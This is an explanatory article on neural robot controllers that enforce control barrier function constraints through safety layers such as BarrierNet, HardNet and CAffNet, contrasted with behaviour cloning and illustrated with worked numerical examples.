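# Neural controllers with built-in barrier constraints, compared with end-to-end imitation learning

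## What is a barrier constraint, and what does an imitation controller lack without one?

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a robot and its surroundings, such as a camera image or the distance to an obstacle, into a command, such as an acceleration or a steering rate. Many learn by imitation. An expert demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network until its commands resemble the expert's. A barrier constraint is an inequality that the command must satisfy at every moment, chosen so that a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. Control engineers developed the modern form of these constraints in the mid-2010s. In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) then placed these constraints in the last layer of a neural network and trained the network through that layer.

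### Copying an expert

An end-to-end imitation controller is a network trained only to reproduce an expert's commands from observations, with no safety constraint on its output. Its designers record pairs, each made of an observation z and the command u* that the expert gave at that moment. The expert can be a person at the controls or an algorithm. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, a successor to BarrierNet, give the example of a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem over and over. Training then lowers the mean squared error, the squared distance between the network's command π(z) and the expert's, averaged over all N pairs:

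MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖π(zᵢ) − uᵢ*‖²

Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that it is still the main basis of large-scale robot control. Its weaknesses therefore matter outside the laboratory too.

One weakness of an imitation controller is that a low average error puts no useful limit on its worst command. Suppose a network matches the expert exactly on 999 test commands and misses by 2 on the thousandth. Its mean squared error is 4/1000, or 0.004, which looks excellent, but if the miss happens in front of a wall, the robot may still hit the wall. A collision may need only one bad command, or a short run of them. In the ABNet experiments, Xiao and colleagues tested nine controllers on steering a simulated robot around an obstacle, with noise added to the input. A merged group of imitation networks had the lowest mean squared error,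 coincidentally also 0.004, but its safety margin was −2.087. Any negative margin means that the robot entered the forbidden region.

The average also covers the wrong states. All the training pairs come from states the expert visited, but once the network controls the robot, its own commands determine where the robot goes next. A small error moves the robot slightly off the expert's path, where examples are scarcer and the next error is likely to be larger, and the process repeats. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call this mismatch between training and deployment "covariate shift" and the resulting growth of error "compounding error".

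Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. If a network errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε errors over a run of T steps. T is squared because the first error can occur at any of T steps, each with probability about ε, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, one would expect 0.1 errors per run on the expert's states, but the bound for the network's own states is 100. In some problems, the number of errors does grow with the square of T.

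Counting errors works for commands from a short list, like "left" and "right", but a steering angle is a real number, and a network almost never matches the expert's number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a harsher result for this continuous case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed control problems with a smooth, deterministic expert and dynamics so stable that disturbances die out exponentially. Even in these problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator can have a deployment error that exceeds the achievable training error by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130.

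The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. The demonstrations fit two different systems about equally well, and a policy that stabilises one destabilises the other. Simchowitz and colleagues say that learners can avoid this problem with demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space, or with less simple policies, such as those that commit to several commands at a time. But when the dynamics are unstable, no algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it in the worst case. The proof would not hold if the learner knew the dynamics, and a barrier constraint supplies some of that knowledge.

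These are worst cases, and ordinary robots may do better. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, asked why manipulation policies often do better when they carry out several commands before taking a new observation. They found that compounding error, the usual explanation, contributes, but less than the fact that human experts act on memory and other information the network never receives.

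Low error on recorded demonstrations is a poor guide to what a robot will do. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of imitation policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then ran them 930 times on a low-cost arm. The policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest pose. Part of this mismatch comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of steps, but two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports that, in simulated robotic chess, training sets of five sizes all led to an error of 22 to 24 millimetres, while success ranged from 8% to 48%.

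Among the runs in which the arm did start, held-out error predicted success well for one of Cowling's policies. But a set of demonstrations cannot contain an arm that fails to start, because the demonstrator always moved. A careful expert also doesn't collide, so the recordings hold few examples of near misses or of how to get out of them, and the error computed on those recordings can't measure what the network would do in those situations.

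The standard fix is to have the expert label the missing states. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, the partly trained network drives, the expert gives the right command for each state the network reached, and the network is retrained on the enlarged data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². However, the robot has to run its imperfect controller to find these states, and the expert has to be available to label them. The guarantee is also still about an average, so it does not rule out individual dangerous commands.

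### From a safe set to a rule for the command

A barrier constraint begins with a model of how the robot moves. The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, determines the motion. For a vehicle driving straight at a wall these are its distance p from the wall and its velocity v. The command u is what the controller chooses, here the acceleration. Most of the theory deals with control-affine dynamics:

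dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, which is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the command. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the command enters linearly. For the vehicle, dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, so f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1).

The safe set is the set of all states that count as safe. Engineers describe it with a barrier function b(x), which is non-negative where the state is safe and negative where it isn't. For the wall, b = p works. For a round obstacle, the usual choice is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the square of the radius to be kept clear, which Kim (2026) discusses in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* The goal is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set always stays in it.

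The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a set has this property in a paper of 1942, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) put into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, restate the theorem in today's notation. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if db/dt ≥ 0 at every point of its edge, that is, wherever b = 0. The reasoning is easy to picture. The value of b changes continuously, so it cannot pass from positive to negative without going through zero. If at zero it never decreases, the state can slide along the edge or turn back inward, but it can't cross. (The theorem also needs b to have a non-zero slope at the edge. Otherwise db/dt could be zero merely because b is flat there, even while the state is on its way out.)

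A condition that bites only at the edge gives a controller no warning. Some earlier work therefore demanded db/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set, which is far too strict: a vehicle a hundred metres from a wall could never move any closer to it. The modern condition lies between these two:

db/dt ≥ −α(b(x))

The function α is the gain. It must be zero at zero and strictly increasing (a class K function), and the simplest choice is a constant multiple, α(b) = kb. With k = 1 per second, b may fall at a rate of at most 4 when it is 4, at most 1 when it is 1, and not at all when it is zero, where the condition becomes Nagumo's. So b(t) never drops below b(0)e^(−kt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A larger gain lets the robot approach the edge faster and react later. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state outside the safe set, b is negative and the same inequality (with α extended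 to negative values) requires b to rise, so the state moves back towards the set. Ames and colleagues count this recovery among the method's practical advantages.

To turn the condition into a rule for the command, write out db/dt with the chain rule. The result is the barrier condition:

∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

At any given moment the state is fixed, so every term in the inequality except u is a number. The inequality is therefore linear in the command u and divides the possible commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half, even when b and f are nonlinear. Enforcing it takes little computation, because a computer can find the allowed command closest to a proposed one by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

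A barrier function is a control barrier function (CBF) only if, at every relevant state, the robot can execute some command that satisfies the barrier condition. Kim stresses that a function taken from the geometry of the scene is only a candidate until someone has checked this. If the function is a CBF, the central theorem says that any controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always satisfies the barrier condition and its command doesn't change too abruptly with the state. This result doesn't depend on the training data or the imitation error. A badly trained network whose commands all meet the condition may drive clumsily or make no progress, but under the theorem's assumptions it does not leave the safe set.

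### Braking for a wall

In the example of the vehicle and the wall, b = p, so db/dt is simply v, which no choice of acceleration can change at that instant. The barrier condition therefore does not constrain the command u. The acceleration appears only when b is differentiated a second time. The number of differentiations needed is the relative degree of the constraint, here 2, which is typical for limits on position when the command is a force or an acceleration. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The rate at which the gap changes depends on the difference between the two speeds, and the acceleration affects only how that difference changes.

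Their solution, the high-order CBF, applies the same idea repeatedly. Start from the barrier function, form the quantity that the ordinary condition would keep non-negative, and treat that quantity as a new barrier function. With constant gains k₁ and k₂, the vehicle needs two rounds:

ψ₀ = p

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + k₁ψ₀ = v + k₁p

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + k₂ψ₁ = u + (k₁ + k₂)v + k₁k₂p

The command now appears, and the requirement ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

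u ≥ −(k₁ + k₂)v − k₁k₂p

A vehicle 4 metres from the wall and approaching at 3 metres per second has p = 4 and v = −3. With both gains set to 1, the right-hand side is 6 − 4 = 2, so the vehicle must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more.

Keeping ψ₂ ≥ 0 is enough to stop the vehicle from crossing the wall. If ψ₁ starts at zero or above, it cannot fall below zero while ψ₂ ≥ 0. By the same argument, if ψ₀, the distance to the wall, starts at zero or above, it cannot fall below zero while ψ₁ ≥ 0. Both starting conditions hold here, since p = 4 and ψ₁ = −3 + 4 = 1. If the vehicle always applies the smallest allowed command, its distance after t seconds is (4 + t)e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

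The starting condition on ψ₁ is easy to overlook, but without it the vehicle can still reach the wall. If the same vehicle approaches at 5 metres per second, the distance is still 4 metres, but ψ₁ starts at −1. With the smallest allowed command, the distance follows (4 − t)e^(−t), and the vehicle reaches the wall very slowly after 4 seconds, even though ψ₂ ≥ 0 holds throughout. The high-order CBF therefore protects a smaller set than "not touching the wall", containing only the combinations of distance and speed for which every function in the chain except the last starts non-negative. Raising k₁ to 1.25 or more would bring this faster start inside the set.

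The gains also determine how cautious the vehicle is. According to the stopping formula that Kim quotes, a vehicle at p = 4 and v = −3 could stop just short of the wall by braking steadily at v²/(2p), or 1.125. With gains of 1, the barrier condition immediately requires braking at 2, more than is physically necessary. With both gains at 2, the limit becomes u ≥ −4, which still lets the vehicle speed up towards the wall, but a vehicle that used all of this freedom would have to brake at about 2.5 some 0.7 seconds later. High gains allow late, hard braking, which the brakes may not be able to deliver. Low gains make the vehicle overly cautious, and gains that are too low exclude the starting state, as when both are 0.5 and ψ₁ is −1.

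An imitation controller in the same spot may have learned from an expert who brakes at 2, and on familiar inputs it will probably output something close to 2. But nothing rules out an output of 1.5, or 0, or a push towards the wall.

### Imitation under a safety requirement

BarrierNet and ABNet address a learning problem that keeps the imitation objective and adds the missing requirement. Given known control-affine dynamics, an expert's commands and one or more barrier functions bⱼ, the designer looks for the network parameters θ that

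minimise the expected value of ℓ(u*, π(x, z | θ)), subject to bⱼ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every j and all t ≥ 0

where ℓ is a measure of the difference between two commands, such as the squared error. The objective is an average over situations, as before. The requirement admits no averaging and extends over the whole future, which is more than anyone can check by running the system. The barrier condition makes the problem manageable, because it replaces a demand on the entire trajectory with a test of the present command, repeated at each step.

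Designers use three strategies, and some combine them. The first is to penalise violations in training, by adding a loss term that grows when the network's commands break the constraint, and then run the network alone. This is the baseline method in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026). The second is to add a safety filter to a finished controller. The filter leaves the network unchanged and uses a quadratic program to change each proposed command as little as the barrier condition allows. The third is to build the constraint into the network as a safety layer and train the two together, so that the gains adapt to the controller instead of being fixed by hand. BarrierNet does this, as do Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026)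 combines the first two strategies, pairing penalties in training with a filter in the network's last layer.

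## How does a network layer keep its output within the barrier constraint?

In BarrierNet, the safety layer is a quadratic program. The earlier layers, which can be of any type, supply part of the program, and the robot's measured state supplies the rest. Because the barrier conditions are constraints of the program, they hold from the first training step, when the weights are still random, as long as an allowed command exists. Newer designs replace the program with a formula, which saves time but has its own restrictions.

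### The quadratic program in BarrierNet

From the observation z, the earlier layers compute a reference command, a cost matrix and the gains. The reference command is what the robot would do if nothing were in the way. The cost matrix H sets how expensive it is to depart from the reference in each component of the command, and each barrier condition j has its own gain kⱼ. The last layer then solves this quadratic program at every time step:

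minimise ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu

subject to ∇bⱼ(x)·f(x) + ∇bⱼ(x)·g(x)u + kⱼ(z)bⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every j, and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The vector F sets the reference, since the minimum without constraints lies at −H⁻¹F. If H is the identity matrix and F = −û, the program finds the allowed command closest to û. If H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, moving the second component one unit from the unconstrained minimum raises the objective as much as moving the first by two, so the layer tends to correct the first.

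In one test, Xiao and colleagues applied the design to cars merging from two roads. Each car must keep a gap to the car ahead of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed v, so b = gap − 1.8v (leaving out a fixed extra distance). A network with two hidden layers reads the positions and speeds of the two cars and outputs a reference acceleration and one gain. Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car drives at 20 metres per second and the car ahead at 18. Then b is 4. The gap shrinks by 2 metres every second, and each unit of acceleration makes the required gap grow by 1.8 metres per second, so the barrier condition is −2 − 1.8u + 4k ≥ 0, or

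u ≤ (4k − 2)/1.8

With a gain of 1, the car may accelerate at up to 1.11 metres per second squared, but with a gain of 0.25, it must brake at 0.56 or more. Either gain keeps the car safe in theory, because the gain makes no difference where b is zero. The proof requires only that the gains are positive and don't change too abruptly with the observation. Designers can ensure this by computing the gains with a smooth, bounded function such as a sigmoid. The trained network needs less than 0.01 seconds per command, while the optimal controller it imitates needs 30 seconds.

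For constraints of relative degree 2, like the vehicle braking for a wall, the layer has two gains and a complication appears. Since k₁ now varies over time, differentiating ψ₁ = v + k₁p gives an extra term, and the condition becomes

u ≥ −(k₁ + k₂)v − (k₁k₂ + dk₁/dt)p

Xiao and colleagues set dk₁/dt to zero, on the grounds that the layer works in discrete time steps. This does no harm while k₁ is steady or rising. But if k₁ falls by 0.5 per second when the wall is 4 metres away, the missing term amounts to 2 metres per second squared of braking, which equals all the braking required in the earlier example with both gains at 1.

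The designer also has to fix the number of constraints before training. A robot that may meet up to five obstacles needs five constraints in its layer, with the unused ones switched off.

### Training through the program

Training the earlier layers requires knowing how the final command changes when F, H or a gain changes. An ordinary layer is a formula that can be differentiated directly, but a quadratic program generally has no formula for its solution. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to find the derivative without one. Every solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities, and differentiating the equations gives the derivative of the solution.

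Write each barrier condition as Aⱼu ≥ cⱼ, where Aⱼ = ∇bⱼ·g and cⱼ = −∇bⱼ·f − kⱼbⱼ. The KKT conditions are then

Hu + F − Aᵀλ = 0

λⱼ(Aⱼu − cⱼ) = 0 for every j

together with Au ≥ c and λ ≥ 0. The number λⱼ, called a multiplier, measures how hard constraint j pushes the command away from where the cost alone would put it. According to the second line, a constraint can push only when the command lies exactly on its boundary, in which case the constraint is active.

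Let ∂ℓ/∂u be the slope of the training loss at the output. In this notation, and leaving aside the borderline case of a constraint that touches the command without pushing it, Amos and Kolter's method is to solve one linear system for two vectors d and e:

Hd − Aᵀe = ∂ℓ/∂u, with Aⱼd = 0 for each active constraint and eⱼ = 0 for each inactive one

The gradients follow directly:

∂ℓ/∂F = −d

∂ℓ/∂H = −½(duᵀ + udᵀ)

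∂ℓ/∂kⱼ = bⱼeⱼ

The first trains the layers that produce the reference command, the second trains the cost matrix and the third trains the gains. The chain rule carries each of them back to the network's weights. The matrix A has nothing to train, because the geometry and the dynamics determine it, and the same goes for the actuator limits, which enter the system as further constraints. (The BarrierNet paper prints its version with a minus sign missing. The signs here follow Amos and Kolter.)

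Suppose the expert in the merging car accelerated at 0.5, while the network proposes 0.8 with a gain k of 0.25. The constraint is active and the output is −0.56. Since the command has only one component, Ad = 0 forces d to be zero, so the reference gets no gradient and the whole error goes to the gain. Raising k by 0.1 raises the output by 0.22, and training keeps raising k towards 0.725, where the limit equals the expert's 0.5. If k had been 1, the constraint would have allowed the proposed 0.8, so e would be zero and the whole error would go to the reference.

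When a command has several components and H is the identity matrix, training adjusts the gain using the part of the error perpendicular to the constraint's boundary, and the reference using the part parallel to it. The loss therefore does not correct the reference in the blocked direction. If the network proposes driving at a wall at 15 metres per second instead of 1.5, the final command is the same, so training does not favour the lower speed. Removing the layer after training would be dangerous, even if the complete controller had imitated the expert perfectly.

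### Why learned gains reduce excess caution

An earlier controller also ended in a quadratic program, but with fixed barriers. Pereira, Exarchos and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs*, introduced the design that Xiao and colleagues call the deep forward-backward (DFB) model. In its original form it has no expert to imitate and learns by minimising a cost. A recurrent network, with two layers that carry memory from step to step and one linear layer, predicts Vₓ, the rate at which the expected future cost changes with each component of the state. The last layer then chooses the command that minimises

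Vₓᵀg(x)u + ½uᵀRu

under a barrier condition with an extra term for random disturbances. R is a fixed weight on effort. The program simulates the system forward to the end of the task, compares the predicted cost and its slope with the true ones, and sends the gradient back through every quadratic program on the way.

The network in DFB learns through the layer, as in BarrierNet, but the barrier function, its gain and R stay fixed at the designer's settings. Training can change only the command that the network passes to the layer, which cannot loosen a constraint. With the gain fixed at 0.25, the merging car has to brake whatever command its network produces, so it can never reproduce an expert who accelerates at 0.5. A designer who fixes the gain has to choose one compromise between caution and late braking for every situation.

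Xiao and colleagues compared the two designs on a robot steering around a round obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. DFB's commands jumped as the robot neared the obstacle, and its path swung wide of the expert's, while BarrierNet's commands and path stayed close to the expert's. They attributed the difference to DFB's barrier conditions becoming active too early, so a better fixed gain would probably have narrowed it. BarrierNet's learned gains follow the demonstrations, so the trained network keeps its distance from obstacles if the expert does.

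### A formula for one constraint

With a single constraint and H equal to the identity matrix, the quadratic program does have a formula for its solution. The task is to find the point closest to the proposed command û among all commands with Au ≥ c, where A is now a single row. If Aû ≥ c already holds, the answer is û. Otherwise the closest allowed point lies on the boundary Au = c, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of Aᵀ. So the answer has the form û + sAᵀ for some number s. Putting this into Au = c gives Aû + s|A|² = c, and therefore s = (c − Aû)/|A|². One expression covers both cases:

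u = û + ReLU(c − Aû)Aᵀ/|A|²

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is so common in neural networks that any standard library can train through this layer without a solver. The formula fails only where A is zero, which means the command has no effect on the barrier function.

For example, suppose a robot moves on a plane and its command is its velocity, u. The robot is at (−2, 0), and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 is centered at the origin. The barrier function is b = |x|² − 1, where x is the robot's position. At (−2, 0), b is 3 and its gradient, 2x, is (−4, 0). With a gain of 1, the barrier condition is −4u₁ ≥ −3, so A = (−4, 0) and c = −3.

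Suppose the network proposes (1.5, 0.2), mostly straight ahead with a slight sideways drift. Then Aû = −6, which is 3 below the limit. With |A|² = 16, the correction is 3 × (−4, 0)/16 = (−0.75, 0), and the output is (0.75, 0.2). The layer halves the speed towards the obstacle and doesn't change the sideways speed. With a gain of 2, the limit c is −6, so the proposal is exactly on the limit and the layer outputs it unchanged.

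If the network had proposed (1.5, 0), the output would be (0.75, 0), and the robot would drive straight at the obstacle, more and more slowly, and never get around it. The projection prevents the collision, but the sideways motion has to come from the earlier layers. This is a good reason to train through the layer, provided that the loss rewards getting past the obstacle or the demonstrations show it.

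### Several constraints without a standard solver

Applying the formula to one constraint after another doesn't work in general, because the second correction can undo the first. (Some later designs do apply such projections in a chosen order, and others run several safety layers side by side.) Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, found a formula that corrects all constraints at once. Stack the rows into a matrix A and the limits into a vector c. For constraints of the form Au ≥ c, HardNet's output is

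u = û + A⁺ReLU(c − Aû), with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

When A has a single row, A⁺ equals Aᵀ/|A|², so the two formulas agree. With more rows, HardNet adjusts the output so that Aⱼu equals its limit for each violated constraint and stays unchanged for the others.

Because of the second property, HardNet does not, in general, return the closest allowed command. For example, a second obstacle of radius 1 at (0, 3), which leaves room for the robot to pass between the two, adds the condition −4u₁ − 6u₂ ≥ −12 when the gain is 1. The proposal (1.5, 0.2) gives −7.2, which satisfies this condition, so the closest allowed command is still (0.75, 0.2). But HardNet keeps the left-hand side at −7.2 while it reduces u₁ to 0.75, so its output is (0.75, 0.7). The new obstacle didn't restrict the robot, yet it more than tripled the robot's sideways speed. Training can compensate, since the network learns which proposals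 lead to good outputs, but a HardNet layer added to a finished controller would distort its commands.

HardNet also requires A to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The matrix can therefore have no more rows than the command has components. One row can carry both a lower and an upper limit, but if a robot has a two-component command, actuator limits on both components take up both rows and leave none for an obstacle. Where the requirement fails, the formula can give unsafe commands. Suppose one obstacle requires a vehicle to brake at 1 or more, another requires 3 or more, and the network's uncorrected command is 0. The two rows are identical, so AAᵀ has no inverse. With the generalised inverse instead, the layer averages the two corrections and brakes at 2, which violates the stricter condition.

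Within these limits, HardNet is fast. Min and Azizan trained it to steer a wheeled robot past two elliptical obstacles, a case with two constraint rows and two command components. It violated no constraints and took 2.7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with 579 for a conventional quadratic program. They also proved that the layer preserves universial approximation, which means that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable target function as closely as desired. The proof bounds the error after projection by a multiple of the error before it. It covers only targets that satisfy the constraints, so it doesn't apply to imitating an expert who approaches obstacles faster than a fixed gain allows. It also doesn't show that training will find the right weights.

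*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the number of constraints and again outputs the closest allowed point. To find this point, it adds a variable for each inequality, which turns the constraints into a set of linear equations and a set of upper and lower limits. Projecting onto either set alone takes one short formula, and an algorithm that alternates between the two converges to the closest allowed point. For training, Πnet differentiates the equation that the final point satisfies, much as OptNet does, but uses an iterative method that avoids building or inverting the large matrix.

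In practice, a controller stops after a finite number of rounds. The linear equations then hold, but the inequalities, including the barrier conditions, hold only approximately. Running more rounds can make the remaining violation arbitrarily small. A designer could also tighten each condition slightly to compensate.

CAffNet avoids this residual error by trying every possibility. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, start from the fact that the closest allowed command to a forbidden proposal always lies on the boundary of one or more constraints. Their layer goes through all sets of constraints that could be active together. For each set it computes a candidate:

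candidate = û − A⁺(Aû − c) + (I − A⁺A)w

Here A and c contain only the rows in that set, and A⁺ is the generalised inverse, which exists for any matrix. The first two terms project û onto the boundaries in the set. The last term moves the result along these boundaries by an amount w that a second network learns. The layer discards candidates that violate any of the original constraints and returns the remaining one closest to û. If û satisfies all the original constraints, the layer returns it unchanged.

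With two obstacles, there are three sets of constraints to try. If w is zero, the candidates in the example are (0.75, 0.2) for the first obstacle, (1.87, 0.75) for the second and (0.75, 1.5) for both. The point (1.87, 0.75) violates the first obstacle's condition. Of the other two, (0.75, 0.2) is closer to the proposal, so it is the quadratic program's solution. This exhaustive search works with any number of constraints, including redundant ones, and Zhao and colleagues proved universal approximation for it too.

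There can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidates for m constraints. In practice, the number depends heavily on how many components the command has, because no set needs more constraints than that. With twenty constraints, a two-component command gives 210 candidates and a six-component command gives 60,459.

CAffNet-Lite, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, shortens the list by trying only single constraints and sets of the largest size. It relies on the learned term w to reach the points in between. The saving is smaller than the change from exponential to polynomial growth that the CAffNet paper describes, because for a robot with a fixed number of command components, the full list already grows polynomially with the number of constraints. For two components, the two lists are identical. On a problem with a five-component output and the equivalent of eleven constraints, the list shrinks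 from 1,023 candidates to 473, and the CAffNet paper reports that training and testing times both fell by about 45%.

The shorter list always contains an allowed command if the actuator limits bound every component. The set of allowed commands then has corners, and the number of independent constraints that meet at each corner equals the number of components in the command. Without such limits, all the candidates can fail. For example, suppose a three-component command has the constraints u₁ ≤ 1, u₂ ≤ 1 and u₁ ≤ 2, and the proposal is (5, 5, 0). The closest allowed command is (1, 1, 0), where two boundaries meet, but CAffNet-Lite tries the constraints only one at a time or all three together. It finds an allowed command only if w is large enough in the right direction.

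### Commands that jump

The basic safety theorem assumes that the command doesn't change too abruptly with the state, and a CAffNet layer can violate this assumption. When two candidates are equally close to the proposal, a tiny movement of the robot can switch the output from one to the other. The learned term w can also cause a jump. In the example with one obstacle, if w is (0, 0.5), the layer leaves the allowed proposal (0.75, 0.2) unchanged but replaces the forbidden proposal (0.76, 0.2) with (0.75, 0.7).

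Zhao and colleagues repair the proof with Filippov solutions, a standard way of defining motion when a command jumps. At a jump, the robot may follow any average of the commands on either side. Those commands satisfy the barrier condition, and because the condition is linear, their averages do too. The barrier function therefore can't fall fast enough for the robot to leave the safe set. The proof still requires that some allowed command exist at every state, and the motors can still receive abrupt commands.

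Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, point out that the solutions of quadratic programs can also vary too sharply for the theorem, or even jump, unless the constraints meet further conditions. They propose a smooth controller that minimises a function which rises to infinity at the boundary of every constraint, so the command always stays strictly inside. Computing this minimum takes time, so they train a network to approximate it. The network's inputs are the coefficients of the constraints, so one network can work for any robot with the same numbers of constraints and command components. But the approximation may violate a constraint slightly. Adding a HardNet or Πnet layer prevents this, though the resulting controller may no longer be smooth.

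### What training through a layer costs

*Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared training times on a small problem in which one car follows another. Each pass through the data took 0.03 seconds for a plain network, 11.0 seconds with a quadratic program as the last layer, and 8.3 seconds with the paper's alternative, the gauge map. The gauge map squeezes the network's output into a box and then stretches the box to fit the set of allowed commands. This spreads the outputs over the whole set, whereas projection with the quadratic program tends to cluster them on the boundary. The stretching needs a starting point inside the set, and finding one usually means solving a simpler optimisation problem at each step.

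Formulas take less computation, but they are still slower than a plain network. Training HardNet on the two-obstacle task took 370 minutes, compared with 256 for a plain network. On a task with three obstacles and limits on the state and the command, a CAffNet controller took 12.0 seconds per pass, compared with 2.9 for a plain network.

These problems all involve one robot and a few constraints. A quadratic-program layer becomes much more expensive as the problem grows, because the exact gradient requires solving a linear system at every time step of every simulated run, and the work grows with the cube of the system's size. In July 2026, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, avoided this step with an approximation. Like Πnet, their layer alternates between easy projections until the result stops changing. The final point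 y then satisfies y = T(y, θ), where T is one round of the algorithm and θ stands for the network's weights. The exact derivative is

dy/dθ = (I − ∂T/∂y)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ

Computing the inverse takes the most work, so Li and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves ∂T/∂θ. The code runs the algorithm to the end without recording anything, then runs one more round and differentiates only that round. Suppose T(y, θ) = 0.5y + θ. The final point is y = 2θ, so the true derivative is 2, while the approximation gives 1. The approximation is half the right size but has the right sign, and training mostly needs the direction. The approximation affects only the learning. The command still comes from the full projection, so the barrier conditions hold as well as they would with an exact gradient.

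Li and colleagues proved that the approximate gradient still points towards lower cost under several assumptions, including, again, that the constraint matrix has full row rank. If each obstacle contributes one condition, their smallest test violates that assumption because it has three obstacles and a command with only two components, but training still succeeded.

The largest test had 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 command components in total. Most earlier work on training through such layers used no more than about 16 state variables. The approximate method needed just under 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the two methods that compute exact gradients exceeded the 16 gigabytes available. On smaller problems, the approximation gave worse results. With 50 robots and two obstacles, the cost accumulated along the way was 75.9 for an exact method and 82.3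 for the approximation. The final cost, which measures how far the robots end from their targets, was 0.13 for the exact method and 0.75 for the approximation.

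## Can several safe controllers be combined without losing safety?

Engineers often average the outputs of several networks to get a steadier result. When each network ends in a safety layer, the averaged command can keep the safety guarantee, provided the layers agree on certain terms. ABNet relies on this. PoSafeNet, a later design from some of the same researchers, deals with constraints that a controller can't satisfy all at once.

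### Many heads, one command

ABNet runs several BarrierNet layers side by side. Each layer belongs to a head, a branch of the network with its own command. Head i reads an observation zᵢ, which can be the full camera image or only a part of it, such as the left lane boundary. From this the head computes its own reference command, cost matrix and gain, and it solves its own quadratic program for a command uᵢ. The robot executes a weighted average of all h commands:

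u = w₁u₁ + … + w_hu_h, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_h = 1

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same in every situation.

For the proof, let ψ be the last function in a constraint's chain before the command appears. In a problem of relative degree 1, ψ is the barrier function b itself. For the vehicle braking for a wall, it is ψ₁ = v + k₁p. Each head's program enforces

∇ψ·f + (∇ψ·g)uᵢ + κᵢψ ≥ 0

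where κᵢ is the head's own gain. Multiply this inequality by wᵢ, which doesn't reverse it because wᵢ isn't negative, and add up the results for all heads. Since the weights sum to one, the first term comes back unchanged, and the second now contains the weighted sum of the commands, which is u:

∇ψ·f + (∇ψ·g)u + (w₁κ₁ + … + w_hκ_h)ψ ≥ 0

So the combined command also satisfies a barrier condition, whose gain is the weighted average of the heads' gains. The last term vanishes where ψ is zero, so ψ cannot decrease there. By Nagumo's theorem, ψ then stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. The same argument applies to each lower function in the chain, down to b, and to every other constraint.

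Suppose the merging car from the previous section has two equally weighted heads, with gains of 0.25 and 1. Their limits are −0.56 and 1.11, so their combined output is at most 0.28, which is exactly the limit for a gain of 0.625.

A negative weight can make the combination unsafe, even if the weights sum to one. Suppose a vehicle must brake at 2 or more, and two heads brake at 2 and 5. Weights of 2 and −1 give a braking value of −1, so the vehicle speeds up towards the wall.

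Every head in ABNet also has to enforce every constraint, so the heads can't each handle a different hazard. A head that looks only at the left lane boundary still needs the barrier condition for the car parked ahead. Its narrow view affects only its reference, cost matrix and gain. If one head braked at the required 2 while another lacked the parked-car constraint and output 0, the average would be 1, which is too little braking.

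A safe average can still be useless. If one head proposes (0.75, 1) to pass to the left of the round obstacle from the previous section, and another proposes (0.75, −1) to pass to its right, the average is (0.75, 0), which never gets the robot around the obstacle.

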